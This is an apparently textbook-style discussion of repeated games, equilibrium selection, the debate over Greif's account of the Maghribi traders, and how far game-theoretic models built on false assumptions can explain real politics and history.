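Suppose the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects) every year, with no known final year. Each plans to cooperate until somebody defects and then to defect forever. With a discount factor of δ, the two choices are worth

Cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

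Defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is at least 1/2. The threat of permanent retaliation is credible, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too. The plans therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

If both players knew which year was the last, they would defect in that year whatever had happened before. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting the year before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain ending harms cooperation less, but it lowers the effective discount factor. If players value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, and there is an even chance each year that they will never meet again, the effective factor is only 0.45 and cooperation fails.

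Milder punishments require more patience. One year of mutual defection is too little, since a defector gains 2 now and loses only 2 the next year. Two years are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a discount factor δ of about 0.62 or more. Slow detection also requires more patience. If a player can defect for two years before the other finds out, even permanent retaliation works only if the discount factor is at least 0.71.

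### The folk theorem

Cooperation is only one of many patterns that retaliation can support. Suppose A defects every other year while B cooperates every year. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to mutual defection forever, B does better to keep cooperating, because mutual defection gives B only 1 a year. The pattern is an equilibrium if both players have a discount factor of at least 0.85.

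The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Any average payoffs that the players could produce together can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the others could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get 1 by defecting, so each must average more than 1.

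The standard version assumes that the game has no known end and that everyone sees what everyone else has done. With three or more players, it must also be possible to punish one player without hurting all the others equally. Cooperation can survive some errors in observation, but if each player sees something different, they may disagree about whether anyone has defected, and therefore about whether to retaliate.

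### Rules that bind a ruler

The same reasoning offers an answer to a problem from the sections on war and democracy, where promises failed because no one could enforce them against a ruler. A constitution can't enforce itself, and the people who enforce it are also players in the game. On the view that institutions are equilibria, a rule binds a ruler if enough people would act together against a violation and each would want to take part when one occurred.

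*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. He first decides whether to violate either group's rights, and the groups then decide separately whether to challenge him.

Suppose a ruler can take 4 a year from either group or from both. A group that challenges him loses 1. If both groups challenge him, he gets nothing and falls from power, but if only one does, he keeps what he took. He can also take 4 from group A and give 1 of it to group B. If the game lasted only a single year, B would accept, because by challenging him it would lose 1 and also give up the gift of 1.

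If the game repeats, the groups can defend each other. Suppose each group expects the other to challenge any violation, and both expect that if either fails to do so, nobody will ever challenge the ruler again and he will take 4 from each group every year. B then gives up 2 this year by defending A, but saves 4 in every later year. It will defend A if its discount factor is at least 1/3. The ruler foresees this and leaves both groups alone.

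Yet the same game has an equilibrium in which the ruler robs A every year and shares the proceeds with B. A does not resist, because it would have to resist alone. In another equilibrium, the ruler robs both.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Suppose the ruler takes 4 from A and calls it an emergency tax. If A challenges him and B joins in, A loses only 1, from the challenge itself. If B regards the tax as lawful and stays out, A loses 5. Leaving later years aside, A should challenge him only if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to join. A ruler can therefore get away with acts that each group privately resents if neither is confident that the other sees them as violations.

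Weingast applies this idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed James II. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things the king must not do, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. In the model, a public list helps because rival parties can all refer to the same limits and expect one another to defend them.

A model that permits both a restrained ruler and a predatory one can explain why either arrangement lasts, since no group gains by changing its behavior alone. It can also identify conditions for restraint, such as enough patience and a shared idea of what the ruler may not do. But to explain why England got a restrained ruler, a theorist has to add something to the model that selects one equilibrium over the other.

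### Choosing among equilibria

Theorists have proposed several ways to choose among equilibria. These methods can give different answers even for the stag hunt from the first section, where hunting stag pays more but is worth the risk only if the other hunter is at least 75 percent likely to join in.

Schelling proposed that people coordinate on focal points, options that stand out for reasons the payoffs don't capture. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet somebody in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Trains from New Haven arrive at that station, so people from elsewhere might have chosen differently. This explanation assumes that players notice the same option and expect each other to notice it. In the stag hunt, stag might stand out because its reward is larger, or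 hare might stand out because it is safer.

History can also coordinate expectations. Hunters who have caught stags together for years will expect to do so again if they see the new hunt as the same kind of situation. This explains why the practice continues, but not how it began.

Evolutionary models assume that people copy whatever has been working best, without reasoning about what others will do. In a village of 100 hunters who meet at random, hunting stag does better than hunting hare only while more than about 75 hunters do it. If people occasionally choose by mistake, about 26 simultaneous mistakes can switch the village from stag to hare, while switching back takes about 75. Over a long enough time, the village therefore hunts hare in nearly all years. But a village that starts with stag may take extremely long to switch. If each hunter makes a mistake in 5 percent of years, independently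 of the others, the chance that 26 or more do so in the same year is below one in 100 billion. The prediction is more useful where people copy only a few neighbors, because a small cluster can then start a change.

Small private uncertainty, as in the model of attacks on a regime, also selects hare if people cannot rule out extreme cases in which one choice is best whatever others do. Both of these methods favor the choice that is better against an opponent equally likely to make either choice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that standard requires more patience than equilibrium alone. Against an opponent equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until betrayed, cooperating until betrayed is the better of the two strategies only if the discount factor is at least 0.6.

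### The Maghribi traders

The best-known attempt to explain a historical institution in this way concerns the Maghribis, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas who could steal them or lie about the price. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used letters that survived in a synagogue at Fustat, in what is now Cairo, to argue that a "coalition" kept agents honest, because an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose business with the others.

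A merchant who had lost nothing to a cheater has no obvious reason to refuse to hire him. In Greif's model, all agents are equally willing to cheat, and merchants and agents sometimes part for outside reasons, such as a change in trade routes. Suppose an agent can steal 18, the discount factor is 0.9, and a merchant and agent have an even chance of parting each year. After parting, an honest agent finds a new merchant at once, but nobody hires a known cheater. If an agent earns w a year more than he could in other work, stealing costs him 0.9w + 0.81w + … = 9w in future pay, so extra pay of 2 a year is enough to keep him honest.

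A merchant would have to offer a known cheater more extra pay than other agents, 22, to keep him honest, because no one else will hire him when the job ends and he has only about 0.82w to lose. So the merchant hires somebody else, even though the cheater is no more dishonest by nature than other agents and nobody would punish the merchant for hiring him. But if everyone expects other merchants to ignore past cheating, a cheater has as much to lose as any other agent, and a merchant he has not cheated has no reason to avoid him. Greif argued that the Maghribis were in the first equilibrium and that the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa were in the second, which the Genoese supplemented with courts.

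Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, challenged this account using the same letters. In the 2012 version, they wrote that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They argued that the traders enforced agreements through the legal system, with some help from a network of trusted associates. Greif (2012) replied case by case in *The Maghribi traders*.

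One case concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem suspected of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abūn. Edwards and Ogilvie answered that the accusation was made in a court of law and that any loss of reputation merely supplemented legal penalties. According to Greif, the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered. In another letter, Abūn complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him. Greif's argument is the stronger one, although he infers the reaction in Sicily from a correspondent's family ties there.

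In another case, a Tunisian agent named Yaḥyā ben Mūsā wrote that people had turned hostile and were withholding money from him. Edwards and Ogilvie linked this to his late father's debts, and saw a trader in Egypt's lawsuit against him as evidence that the legal system worked. Greif replied that the trader's earlier appeals to the court had achieved nothing, and that the trader was now threatening to tell Jewish communities "in east and west". The trader was evidently using both the court and publicity.

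A third trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold an associate's pepper cheaply, later got a better price for his own, and shared the gain without being obliged to. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end the partnership smoothly, and the letter is consistent with either motive.

Greif also counted lawsuits, and found at most four over agency among Maghribis in all the references Edwards and Ogilvie gave. In a collection of 745 documents, at most six record court disputes over trade. These counts show that lawsuits were rare, but an effective court might also produce few lawsuits, because agents would be afraid to cheat. Greif makes this point himself, so he also relies on evidence that the courts were weak. Jewish courts, for example, had little power over an agent who moved abroad. Edwards and Ogilvie object that records from Muslim courts, written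 in Arabic script, were less likely to reach the synagogue. Greif replies that many Arabic documents did survive there, including records of other kinds of dispute.

His comparison with Genoa tests more of the theory:

| | Maghribis | Genoa |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 1–2% of agents and partners were Muslim | At least 18% of the value sent abroad through agents went with non-Genoese |
| Traders who acted as both merchant and agent | 71% | 21% |

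The model predicts both differences. An outsider expects no future work from the group, so he has less to lose by cheating a member. A merchant who also uses agents has his own goods at risk if he cheats. But the figures on outsiders measure different things, and the evidence comes mainly from notaries' contracts for the Genoese and from letters for the Maghribis. Shared language and family ties could also have kept business within the group, although Greif notes that Jews and Muslims cooperated readily in other kinds of business.

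Despite the tone of their debate, Greif and his critics now both accept that courts and reputation mattered, and they disagree about whether the mixture differed from Europe's. In *Debate Regarding the Maghribi Traders*, Greif notes that in 2008 his critics called the legal system the main means of enforcement, but in 2012 they said its relative importance could not be determined. He also says he never denied that Maghribis used courts and never claimed that they formed an exclusive group.

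The letters support Greif's claim that news of misconduct spread and traders lost business as a result, but they are weaker evidence for his explanation of why. Merchants might have shunned Abūn simply because they thought he was dishonest by nature, whether or not they expected others to shun him too. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) offers two more models of the same traders, using features of their organization that Greif's analysis did not use. Several equilibrium explanations can therefore fit much the same practices.

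Greif uses culture and history to explain why the two groups ended up in different equilibria. The Maghribis had absorbed a Muslim duty to right wrongs and a Jewish idea of mutual responsibility, and as migrants they kept in close touch. He argues that Christianity in Genoa put more emphasis on the individual. He avoids explaining behavior by culture alone, since he allows only beliefs that people would have reason to act on if others shared them. But both sets of beliefs meet that condition, so he has to rely on the cultural evidence to explain why each group held the beliefs it did. If the Genoese had punished cheaters together, a historian could have explained that too, by citing the guilds and monasteries of medieval Christians.

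### Can a fitted story be evidence?

Greif and Weingast wrote *Analytic Narratives* (1998) with Robert Bates, Margaret Levi and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal. Each author took a historical episode, identified the main actors and their options, and explained the outcome as an equilibrium of a game. Jon Elster, a political theorist long interested in rational choice, reviewed the book in *Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition* (2000). He objected that people often act from motives other than rational calculation, that the book treated large groups as single actors, and that it gave too little evidence of what the actors wanted and believed.

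*Analytic Narratives Revisited* replies that unique events are too important to leave out of rational choice theory, which its advocates had mostly applied to situations that recur or can be measured. That is a good reason to attempt such explanations, but it does not answer Elster's demand for evidence about motives. The economic historian Gregory Clark raised a related objection in a 2007 review of Greif's work. In passages reproduced in *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, he wrote that "the same observable elements" can accompany radically different equilibria, and doubted that the method differed much from a business-school case study.

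The folk theorem strengthens this criticism. If patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behavior, an equilibrium that matches a known outcome is easy to find and adds little evidence that the actors were playing that game. Greif agrees that generating the observed behavior is not enough to support a model. An explanation gains support when it also predicts something that the theorist did not use to build it and that rival explanations make less likely. The share of Maghribis who worked as both merchants and agents is modest evidence of this kind. *Analytic narratives and case studies*, a later chapter on the method, acknowledges that not every puzzle suits modeling. If cases are chosen because they suit it, successes among them cannot show how often such models would work elsewhere.

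Weingast's model is harder to test. If a historian infers that citizens agreed on the limits of power from the fact that their ruler respected those limits, the explanation is circular. The historian would need evidence of what rival groups regarded as a violation before the ruler decided whether to commit one, both in countries where rulers committed violations and in countries where they didn't.

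## What a model with false assumptions can show

Almost every model in the preceding sections makes assumptions its author knew were false. States are not single decision-makers, a social class doesn't revolt as one, and voters don't toss coins. The results still follow from the assumptions, but they are facts about imaginary players. Theorists disagree on what such results can show about the model's target, the real system they want to understand.

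### Judging models by their predictions

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that false assumptions do no harm if a theory accurately predicts what it is meant to explain. He reasoned that no theory has fully realistic assumptions, because every theory leaves something out, and that only a theory's predictions can show whether its assumptions are realistic enough. For example, an observer who assumes that an expert billiard player calculates the paths of the balls will predict his shots well, even though the player does no calculations.

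But a model can predict well for the wrong reason and then fail when conditions change. In the section on bargaining, A could sell a machine for 40 but split 100 evenly with B, because the sale was only an outside option. An analyst who mistakes the 40 for a disagreement payoff and gives A a bargaining weight of 1/6 also gets the 50–50 split exactly right. The two models disagree at other sale prices:

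| Sale price | A's share, correct model | A's share, mistaken model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 17 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 67 |

Friedman could reply that bargains struck at other prices would expose the mistake. But governments often want to know what a reform would do before anyone has tried it, so they have to examine the assumptions. Here, that means asking whether A earns anything from the machine during the talks. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared this to looking under the hood of a used car, where a buyer can learn things that a short test drive cannot reveal.

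As mentioned in the first section, Green and Shapiro charged in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) that few such models had survived testing. Voting was one of their main examples. Suppose that voting takes time and effort worth 10, that victory for the right candidate is worth 1,000, and that one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit is then 0.001, so nobody should vote. To explain why millions do, theorists added a sense of civic duty to the payoffs. If that sense of duty is worth more than 10, voting is rational, but often the only evidence for this payoff is that people vote. Green and Shapiro complained that theorists too often adjusted their models after the fact or excluded the cases that didn't fit.

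Bernard Grofman had already argued that such models should explain changes in turnout, not its level. If people's sense of duty varies, raising the cost of voting from 10 to 12 will keep everyone whose sense of duty is worth between 10 and 12 at home. This prediction is testable, but it hardly requires game theory. Kenneth Shepsle replied that scholars should not abandon a theory until they have a better one, which is a reason to keep using a model but not to believe it. James Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, objected to the "common sense" view of science behind the criticism.

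Later, more demanding tests have had mixed results. The study of Russia's Great Reforms supported Acemoglu and Robinson's distinctive prediction about unrest, but the Hong Kong study contradicted the usual models of protest.

### Maps

Clarke and Primo (2007), in *Modernizing Political Science*, think political scientists put far too much weight on prediction. They compare a model to a map. A subway map may bear little resemblance to the geography of the city, yet commuters can't do without it, and it makes no sense to call it true or false. Its users need to know whether it is similar enough to the world for a particular purpose. Clarke and Primo list five purposes for models:

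| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Giving insight into a general class of problems | Baron and Ferejohn's model of legislative bargaining |
| Organizing known facts | Christopher Achen's model of how young people choose a party |
| Producing surprising ideas to investigate | Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, who gains from a harsher status quo |
| Exploring causes through "what if" questions | A model of President Jefferson's conflict with Chief Justice Marshall over judicial review |
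| Forecasting | Models of US presidential elections |

Achen assumed that people support the party they expect to benefit them most. New voters have no experience of their own, so they rely on that of their parents, whose place in society is similar. This explains why children tend to share their parents' party and why so many young people are independents. Achen designed the model to fit these facts, so fitting them doesn't test it. But the model also implies that young people will start out nearer the center if the parties have changed their policies a lot since their parents' time, which nobody had investigated.

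Clarke and Primo argue that testing a model's deductions cannot test the model. If its assumptions are true, its predictions must be true too, so a test is redundant. If some assumptions are false, the predictions may still be true, so a correct prediction does not show that the assumptions are true. A wrong prediction shows only that some assumption is false, which was already known. In a random sample of 74 articles from three leading journals, they found that 46 percent used or promoted this kind of testing.

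The logic is sound as an objection to testing whether every assumption is exactly true, but researchers usually want to know instead whether the process in the model also operates in the target. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of this at 50 percent. She thinks a surprising prediction has a 90 percent chance of coming true if the process operates and 30 percent if it doesn't. If the prediction comes true, she should raise her estimate to 75 percent, and if it fails, she should lower it to about 13 percent. Clarke and Primo do allow researchers to assess how similar a model is to its target, which includes much of what others call testing.

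### Fables

Johnson's *Models-As-Fables* (2020) argues that political scientists use models for conceptual purposes, as people use fables. The moral of the prisoner's dilemma is that people with a common interest may still fail to cooperate, which is a reason to study closely how groups like Ostrom's fishers succeed in cooperating. The moral of McKelvey's work on voting cycles, and of the legislative models that followed, is that small rule changes can have large effects.

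A reply, *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021), argues that models do make predictions, but conditional ones. For example, if two people have the preferences in the prisoner's dilemma and face its rules, they will end up with an outcome that is worse for both than cooperating. Such a prediction does not forecast a particular event, just as plate tectonics explains earthquakes without letting geologists predict when one will strike. The reply concedes that the dispute may be partly verbal, since one side uses "moral" for what the other calls a conditional prediction.

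Two coherent models can reach opposite conclusions. In some models of protest, a large crowd encourages people to join, and in others it encourages them to stay home. Only evidence, such as the Hong Kong surveys, can show which kind of model fits a particular march.

### What a proof guarantees

Richard Rumelt, a scholar of business strategy, complained that game theorists could explain even a bank president setting his trousers on fire in the street. Steven Postrel took up the challenge in 1991. In a simple version, depositors can't tell sound banks from unsound ones, and attracting them is worth 10 to any president. Burning his trousers lowers the payoff of a sound bank's president by 5, perhaps because his bonus will pay for new trousers and a doctor, and that of an unsound bank's president by 15. In one equilibrium, only presidents of sound banks burn their trousers, and depositors trust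 only them.

Replacing "burning his trousers" with "inviting an independent audit" makes the model look sensible without changing the mathematics. It is a version of Michael Spence's signaling model, which originally described workers who get an education to prove their ability. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, describe how economists have reused it for dividends, warranties and prenuptial agreements. The proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumed costs, but it can't establish that real audits cost unsound banks more than sound ones. Somebody has to check that, and the precision of the algebra can make this easy to forget.

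A dispute about the causes of war shows how much a model's conclusions can depend on its setup. Many scholars have argued that wars start when both sides are optimistic about winning. In 2007 Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay published a proof that this cannot happen between rational states. They drew on a result about trade. Someone eager to swap an asset may know something bad about it, so the other trader should reconsider. Likewise, a state should become less confident of winning when it sees that its opponent is willing to fight.

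Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that Fey and Ramsay's proof needs two assumptions together. Either side must be able to prevent war by choosing to negotiate, and the terms of the settlement must not depend on what the two sides do. A state often can't walk away from an attacker as a trader can from a trade. Slantchev and Tarar found no mistake in the mathematics, so they had to persuade readers that the assumptions misdescribed a crisis, as anyone would in an ordinary argument. Fey and Ramsay remained unconvinced.

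### Which assumptions have to be realistic

In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik argued that only a model's critical assumptions need to be realistic. Which assumptions are critical depends on what one wants to conclude. Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a good at price P. In one model, many competing sellers together supply P units. In the other, a single seller can make any amount at a cost of 20 per unit.

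| | Competing sellers | Single seller |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50 units at a price of 50 | 40 units at a price of 60 |
| Tax of 10 per unit | 45 units at a price of 55 | 35 units at a price of 65 |
| Price ceiling of 40 | 40 units at a price of 40 | 60 units at a price of 40 |

The tax raises the price by 5 in both models, so an economist studying only its effect on the price need not worry much about how competitive the market is. But the price ceiling reduces sales when sellers compete and increases them when there is only one seller, so an economist studying its effect on supply must find out whether sellers compete.

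Theorists look for critical assumptions through robustness analysis, changing the assumptions to see whether a result still holds. The square-root rule for voting weights fails when neighbors' votes are correlated. Aydinonat (2024), in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, discusses another famous failure. In 1929 Harold Hotelling modeled two sellers who choose where to stand along a line, and concluded that they would end up side by side. Half a century later, Claude d'Aspremont and two co-authors showed that when the sellers stand close together, no pair of prices is an equilibrium. If transport costs rise with the square of the distance, equilibrium prices exist again, but the sellers no longer cluster.

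Passing such robustness checks is weaker evidence than it looks, because theorists choose which alternatives to try and all the versions may share the same false assumption. If twenty models of war treat every state as a single player, their agreement is no evidence about states with divided governments. Aydinonat adds that a collection of models still describes only imaginary worlds, so robustness alone can't justify a claim about the real one.

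### Prediction and critique

Gilboa and colleagues offer a way to use a theory when a situation has several plausible models. They say a theory *predicts* an outcome if the outcome follows in every plausible model. A theory *critiques* an argument by showing that the argument holds in only some of these models, or in none.

They illustrate this with the ultimatum game. Here are three ways to model it when the players divide 100, all solved by subgame-perfect equilibrium:

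| Responder's preferences | What the proposer knows | Offer | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | The responder's preferences | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses less than 30 | The responder's preferences | 30 | 100% |
| Refuses less than 20 (80% chance) or less than 40 (20% chance) | Only these chances | 20 | 80% |

In the last row, offering 20 gives the proposer an expected 0.8 × 80 = 64, while a safe offer of 40 leaves 60. If these were the only plausible models, game theory would predict that nobody offers more than half. It would not predict that responders accept offers of almost nothing, because that happens only in the first model. But it would show that the argument that responders must accept any offer because they are rational depends on a hidden assumption that they care only about money.

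When responders reject an offer of 1 out of 100, Gilboa and colleagues would therefore question the assumed payoffs before the solution concept. In other cases it is less obvious which to question. Someone arrives at a concert without the $50 ticket he bought and refuses to buy another because he would be "paying twice". Many economists would keep their assumptions about his preferences and say that he has made a mistake, since the first $50 is gone whatever he does. He might answer that he would have spent the concert regretting his carelessness.

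This freedom to redescribe payoffs could make game theory impossible to refute. Gilboa and colleagues accept that it works more like a conceptual framework than a specific theory. Observations refute a specific theory if they contradict even one suitable model of the situation, but they refute a framework only if they contradict every suitable model. Gilboa and colleagues quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's remark that "theories are not refuted; they are embarrassed". A framework is embarrassed in this sense when its defenders need increasingly far-fetched models to save it.

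The definitions don't specify which models are plausible. Gilboa and colleagues regard that as a matter of common sense and of what a profession accepts. A narrow-minded profession could therefore turn a weak conclusion into a prediction by refusing to consider alternatives. Gilboa and colleagues also prove that, even with an agreed list of models, checking whether a conclusion holds in all of them is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

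### The step from the model to the world

Gilboa and colleagues describe modeling as translation, in which an economist translates a real situation into a model, solves it, and translates the answer back. Aydinonat objects that this account ignores the distortions that simplifying assumptions introduce, which can affect the features that matter. In earlier work, the same economists had treated models as analogies and left readers to judge how similar a model was to their problem. Aydinonat finds this too vague to justify any conclusion, because anything resembles anything else in some respect.

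He proposes treating a model as a device for making arguments. Deriving the result is one argument, and it can be perfectly valid. Applying the result to the world is another, with premises of its own. Suppose someone uses Hotelling's model to explain why competing airlines schedule their flights at nearly the same times:

1. In textbook versions of the model, sellers who can't compete on price locate next to each other.
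2. Departure times are like locations along a line.
3. Airlines respond to competition much as the sellers do.
4. Airlines compete only on price and departure time.
5. Regulation prevented them from competing on price.
6. They therefore scheduled their flights close together.

Only the first premise comes from the model. The fourth is false as stated, since airlines also compete on service and routes, so someone has to show that this doesn't matter here. Even then, the argument gives only a possible explanation until evidence shows that competition for passengers, rather than, say, a shortage of airport slots, produced the timetable.

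The same gap appears in policy debates. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars lead people to drive less carefully, which offsets some of the benefit. An economist might cite his model against compulsory face masks and demand that the government first prove that people won't take more risks when masked. Gilboa and colleagues think a model can shift the burden of proof in this way. Aydinonat replies that the economist has offered no evidence that the model applies to masks, and that studies of drivers have given mixed results. A critic needs less evidence than a forecaster, because one plausible exception can expose a gap in an argument, but she still has to show that the exception is plausible. *Economic Models in the Wild* (2026), which analyzes how models function in policy arguments, suggests that scholars still lack a framework for examining the different uses of models.

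### Linking a model to evidence

Most models support claims about what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Ashworth, Berry and Bueno de Mesquita (2021), in *All Else Equal*, explain that this condition requires different things of theorists and of those who work with data. A theorist might hold everything else fixed in a model and show that more repression reduces protest. Comparing repressive countries with tolerant ones won't test this, because governments may use more repression where more people oppose them. A researcher needs to compare cases where opposition is similar but repression differs, for example because of chance.

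Even a well-designed comparison can measure the wrong thing. Suppose 10,000 extra protesters raise the chance of a government concession by 8 percentage points, 3 because they disrupt the city and 5 because they reveal how angry people are. A researcher estimates the effect by comparing protests on dry and rainy days. If officials know that rain keeps people at home, they won't take the bigger crowd on a dry day as a sign of anger, and the researcher will find an effect of only 3 points. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson (2020) call the general difficulty *The Commensurability Problem* and study it when one group's behavior affects another's both directly and by revealing information.

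The data must also measure what the model's variables represent. In models of deterrence, strength that a defender reveals during a crisis should make a challenger more likely to back down. Researchers tested this with a 1984 dataset by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, assuming that one of its variables measured forces at the point of conflict. But Huth and Russett had calculated that variable from each country's overall military strength, adjusted for distance, because figures for local forces were too hard to get. Both sides could have known those numbers before the crisis began.

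In *One Hand Washes the Other*, a review of the book by Ashworth and his co-authors, Shalizi agrees that formal models and careful data analysis depend on each other. Models help researchers decide which of many possible effects are worth estimating, and methods for finding causes rely on assumptions about how the world works. But he doubts that theories make only all-else-equal claims, since some models of whole economies imply much more.

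In structural estimation, the researcher assumes that people played the model's equilibrium and looks for the payoffs or other quantities that best explain what they did. In the Baron–Ferejohn model with three members and majority rule, the proposer keeps 1 − δ/3. If proposers keep 73 percent on average, δ must be about 0.8. The researcher can then predict that under unanimity, a rule the committee has never used, the proposer would keep 1 − 2δ/3, or about 47 percent.

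The method's main attraction is that it can predict the effects of untried rules, but those predictions depend on the model being right. If proposers kept only 41 percent under majority rule, δ would have to be 1.77, meaning that people preferred to receive their money later. That estimate is absurd enough to show that something is wrong with the model. But if the researcher also let members dislike unequal offers, the model could fit 41 percent with a reasonable δ, whether or not members really disliked them. A fairer test is to estimate the quantities under one rule and check the predictions under another.

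Case studies can test assumptions directly. In the budget game, an assembly that expects a veto sends mild cuts. Suppose a real assembly sent mild cuts, but its leaders' private papers show that they never thought about a veto and simply disliked deep cuts. The model would then predict the right outcome but give the wrong explanation. *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* defends prediction, but accepts that checking only outcomes can show that they are consistent with a model, not that its mechanism produced them. Case studies have limits too, because politicians hide their motives, many records are lost, and one well-documented case can't show how common the mechanism is.

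### What a researcher has to show

Before asserting a model's result about a real system, a researcher should be able to show:

- that the result follows from the stated assumptions, including the solution concept and any rule for choosing among several equilibria
- what each player, action and payoff in the model corresponds to in the real system, and that the data measure those things
- which assumptions are critical to this particular conclusion, after trying plausible alternatives
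- evidence that the critical assumptions hold in this case, preferably from before the outcome was known
- whether the evidence supports the size of the predicted effect or only its direction
- at least one correct prediction that the researcher did not use to build the model and that rival explanations make less likely
- what happened in other cases where the same conditions held, including those where the predicted outcome did not occur

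## Informal game-theory arguments and their unstated premises

Most strategic reasoning about politics never becomes a formal model. A columnist writes that an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, or that a company has no incentive to settle a strike because it has all the leverage. Such informal game-theory arguments use words like "dilemma", "equilibrium", "incentive" or "leverage" to reach a conclusion without stating the game. The conclusion may be right, but nobody can check whether it follows without the missing premises. In the strike example, "leverage" could mean that the company still earns money during the talks or that it could permanently replace the strikers, and these affect the bargain differently.

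### Making the game explicit

A reader can reconstruct the game by asking seven questions:

1. Players: who decides, and does any "player" stand for a group whose members might disagree?
2. Actions: what can each player do, including nothing?
3. Payoffs: how does each player rank every combination of actions, and what is the evidence?
4. Information: what does each player know when acting, and what do they expect the others to do?
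5. Timing: who moves first, who can respond, and will the players meet again?
6. Enforcement: who would carry out the promises and penalties, and why?
7. Solution concept: why expect this outcome and not another that the same game allows?

The next step is to replace one answer at a time with a plausible alternative and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, that answer is a critical assumption and needs evidence.

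Even a careful list of outcomes can be incomplete. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 memo in which a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Britain would be "much worse off". If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent its money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

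Adding the fourth outcome exposes another gap. Suppose the railway costs 4, and Britain loses 10 if only Russia builds. Nicholson did not say whether the advantage of building alone was worth its cost, so let it be worth either 3 or 5. Britain's payoffs are then:

| | Russia doesn't build | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain doesn't build | 0 | −10 |
| Britain builds, advantage worth 3 | −1 | −4 |
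| Britain builds, advantage worth 5 | 1 | −4 |

If the advantage is worth 5, Britain does better by building whether or not Russia does. If Russia's payoffs are similar, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the advantage is worth only 3, the game is a stag hunt, and Britain should build only if it thinks the chance that Russia will build is more than 1/7. Nicholson's advice could be right in either game. But in the stag hunt, believable assurances from both sides could have saved them both the money.

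The outcome also depends on timing. If each government could see the other start work and catch up without loss, neither could hope to have the only railway. Starting one would then lead to −4 instead of 0, so neither would start, even if the advantage of building alone were worth 5.

### "This is a prisoner's dilemma, so everyone will defect"

The biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons is probably the most famous source of this argument, although other writers modeled it as a prisoner's dilemma. Hardin imagined herders who share a pasture. Each gets all the profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture.

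Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 30 of damage, which all ten share equally. The owner gains 7 and the other nine lose 27 between them. Each herder does better by adding a cow whatever the others do.

A fine of 8 per extra cow would reverse this conclusion if somebody collected it. The Swiss villagers whom Ostrom studied had a rule of this kind. The conclusion could also change if the pasture responded differently to grazing. Suppose it can feed 100 cows without damage, but one more would destroy it and each herder would lose 50. Once there are 100 cows, nobody gains by adding another, and the herders' problem is to agree on how many each may keep.

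Hardin wanted communities to agree on binding restrictions, and he later accepted that he should have specified an *unmanaged* commons. People who cite him to show that sharing always fails leave out the premise that nobody manages the pasture.

Arguments about arms races often rest on a doubtful premise about what the states want. In Jervis's analysis, two states are in a stag hunt if each would most like both to disarm, and in a prisoner's dilemma if each would most like to be the only one with arms. They may arm in either case. Even in a stag hunt, a government may fear that the other has misunderstood the situation or cannot control its impulses, and voicing this suspicion makes the other side more suspicious too. An observer therefore can't tell from the arms race alone which game the states are playing.

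Jervis thinks reassurance is difficult even when both sides prefer to disarm, because leaders cannot bind their successors and weapons meant for defense often threaten others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade.

Whether a state can wait to see if its rival arms depends largely on what it would lose by starting late. Americans who opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. Their disagreement about this one payoff could have led the two groups to give opposite advice even if they agreed on everything else about the game.

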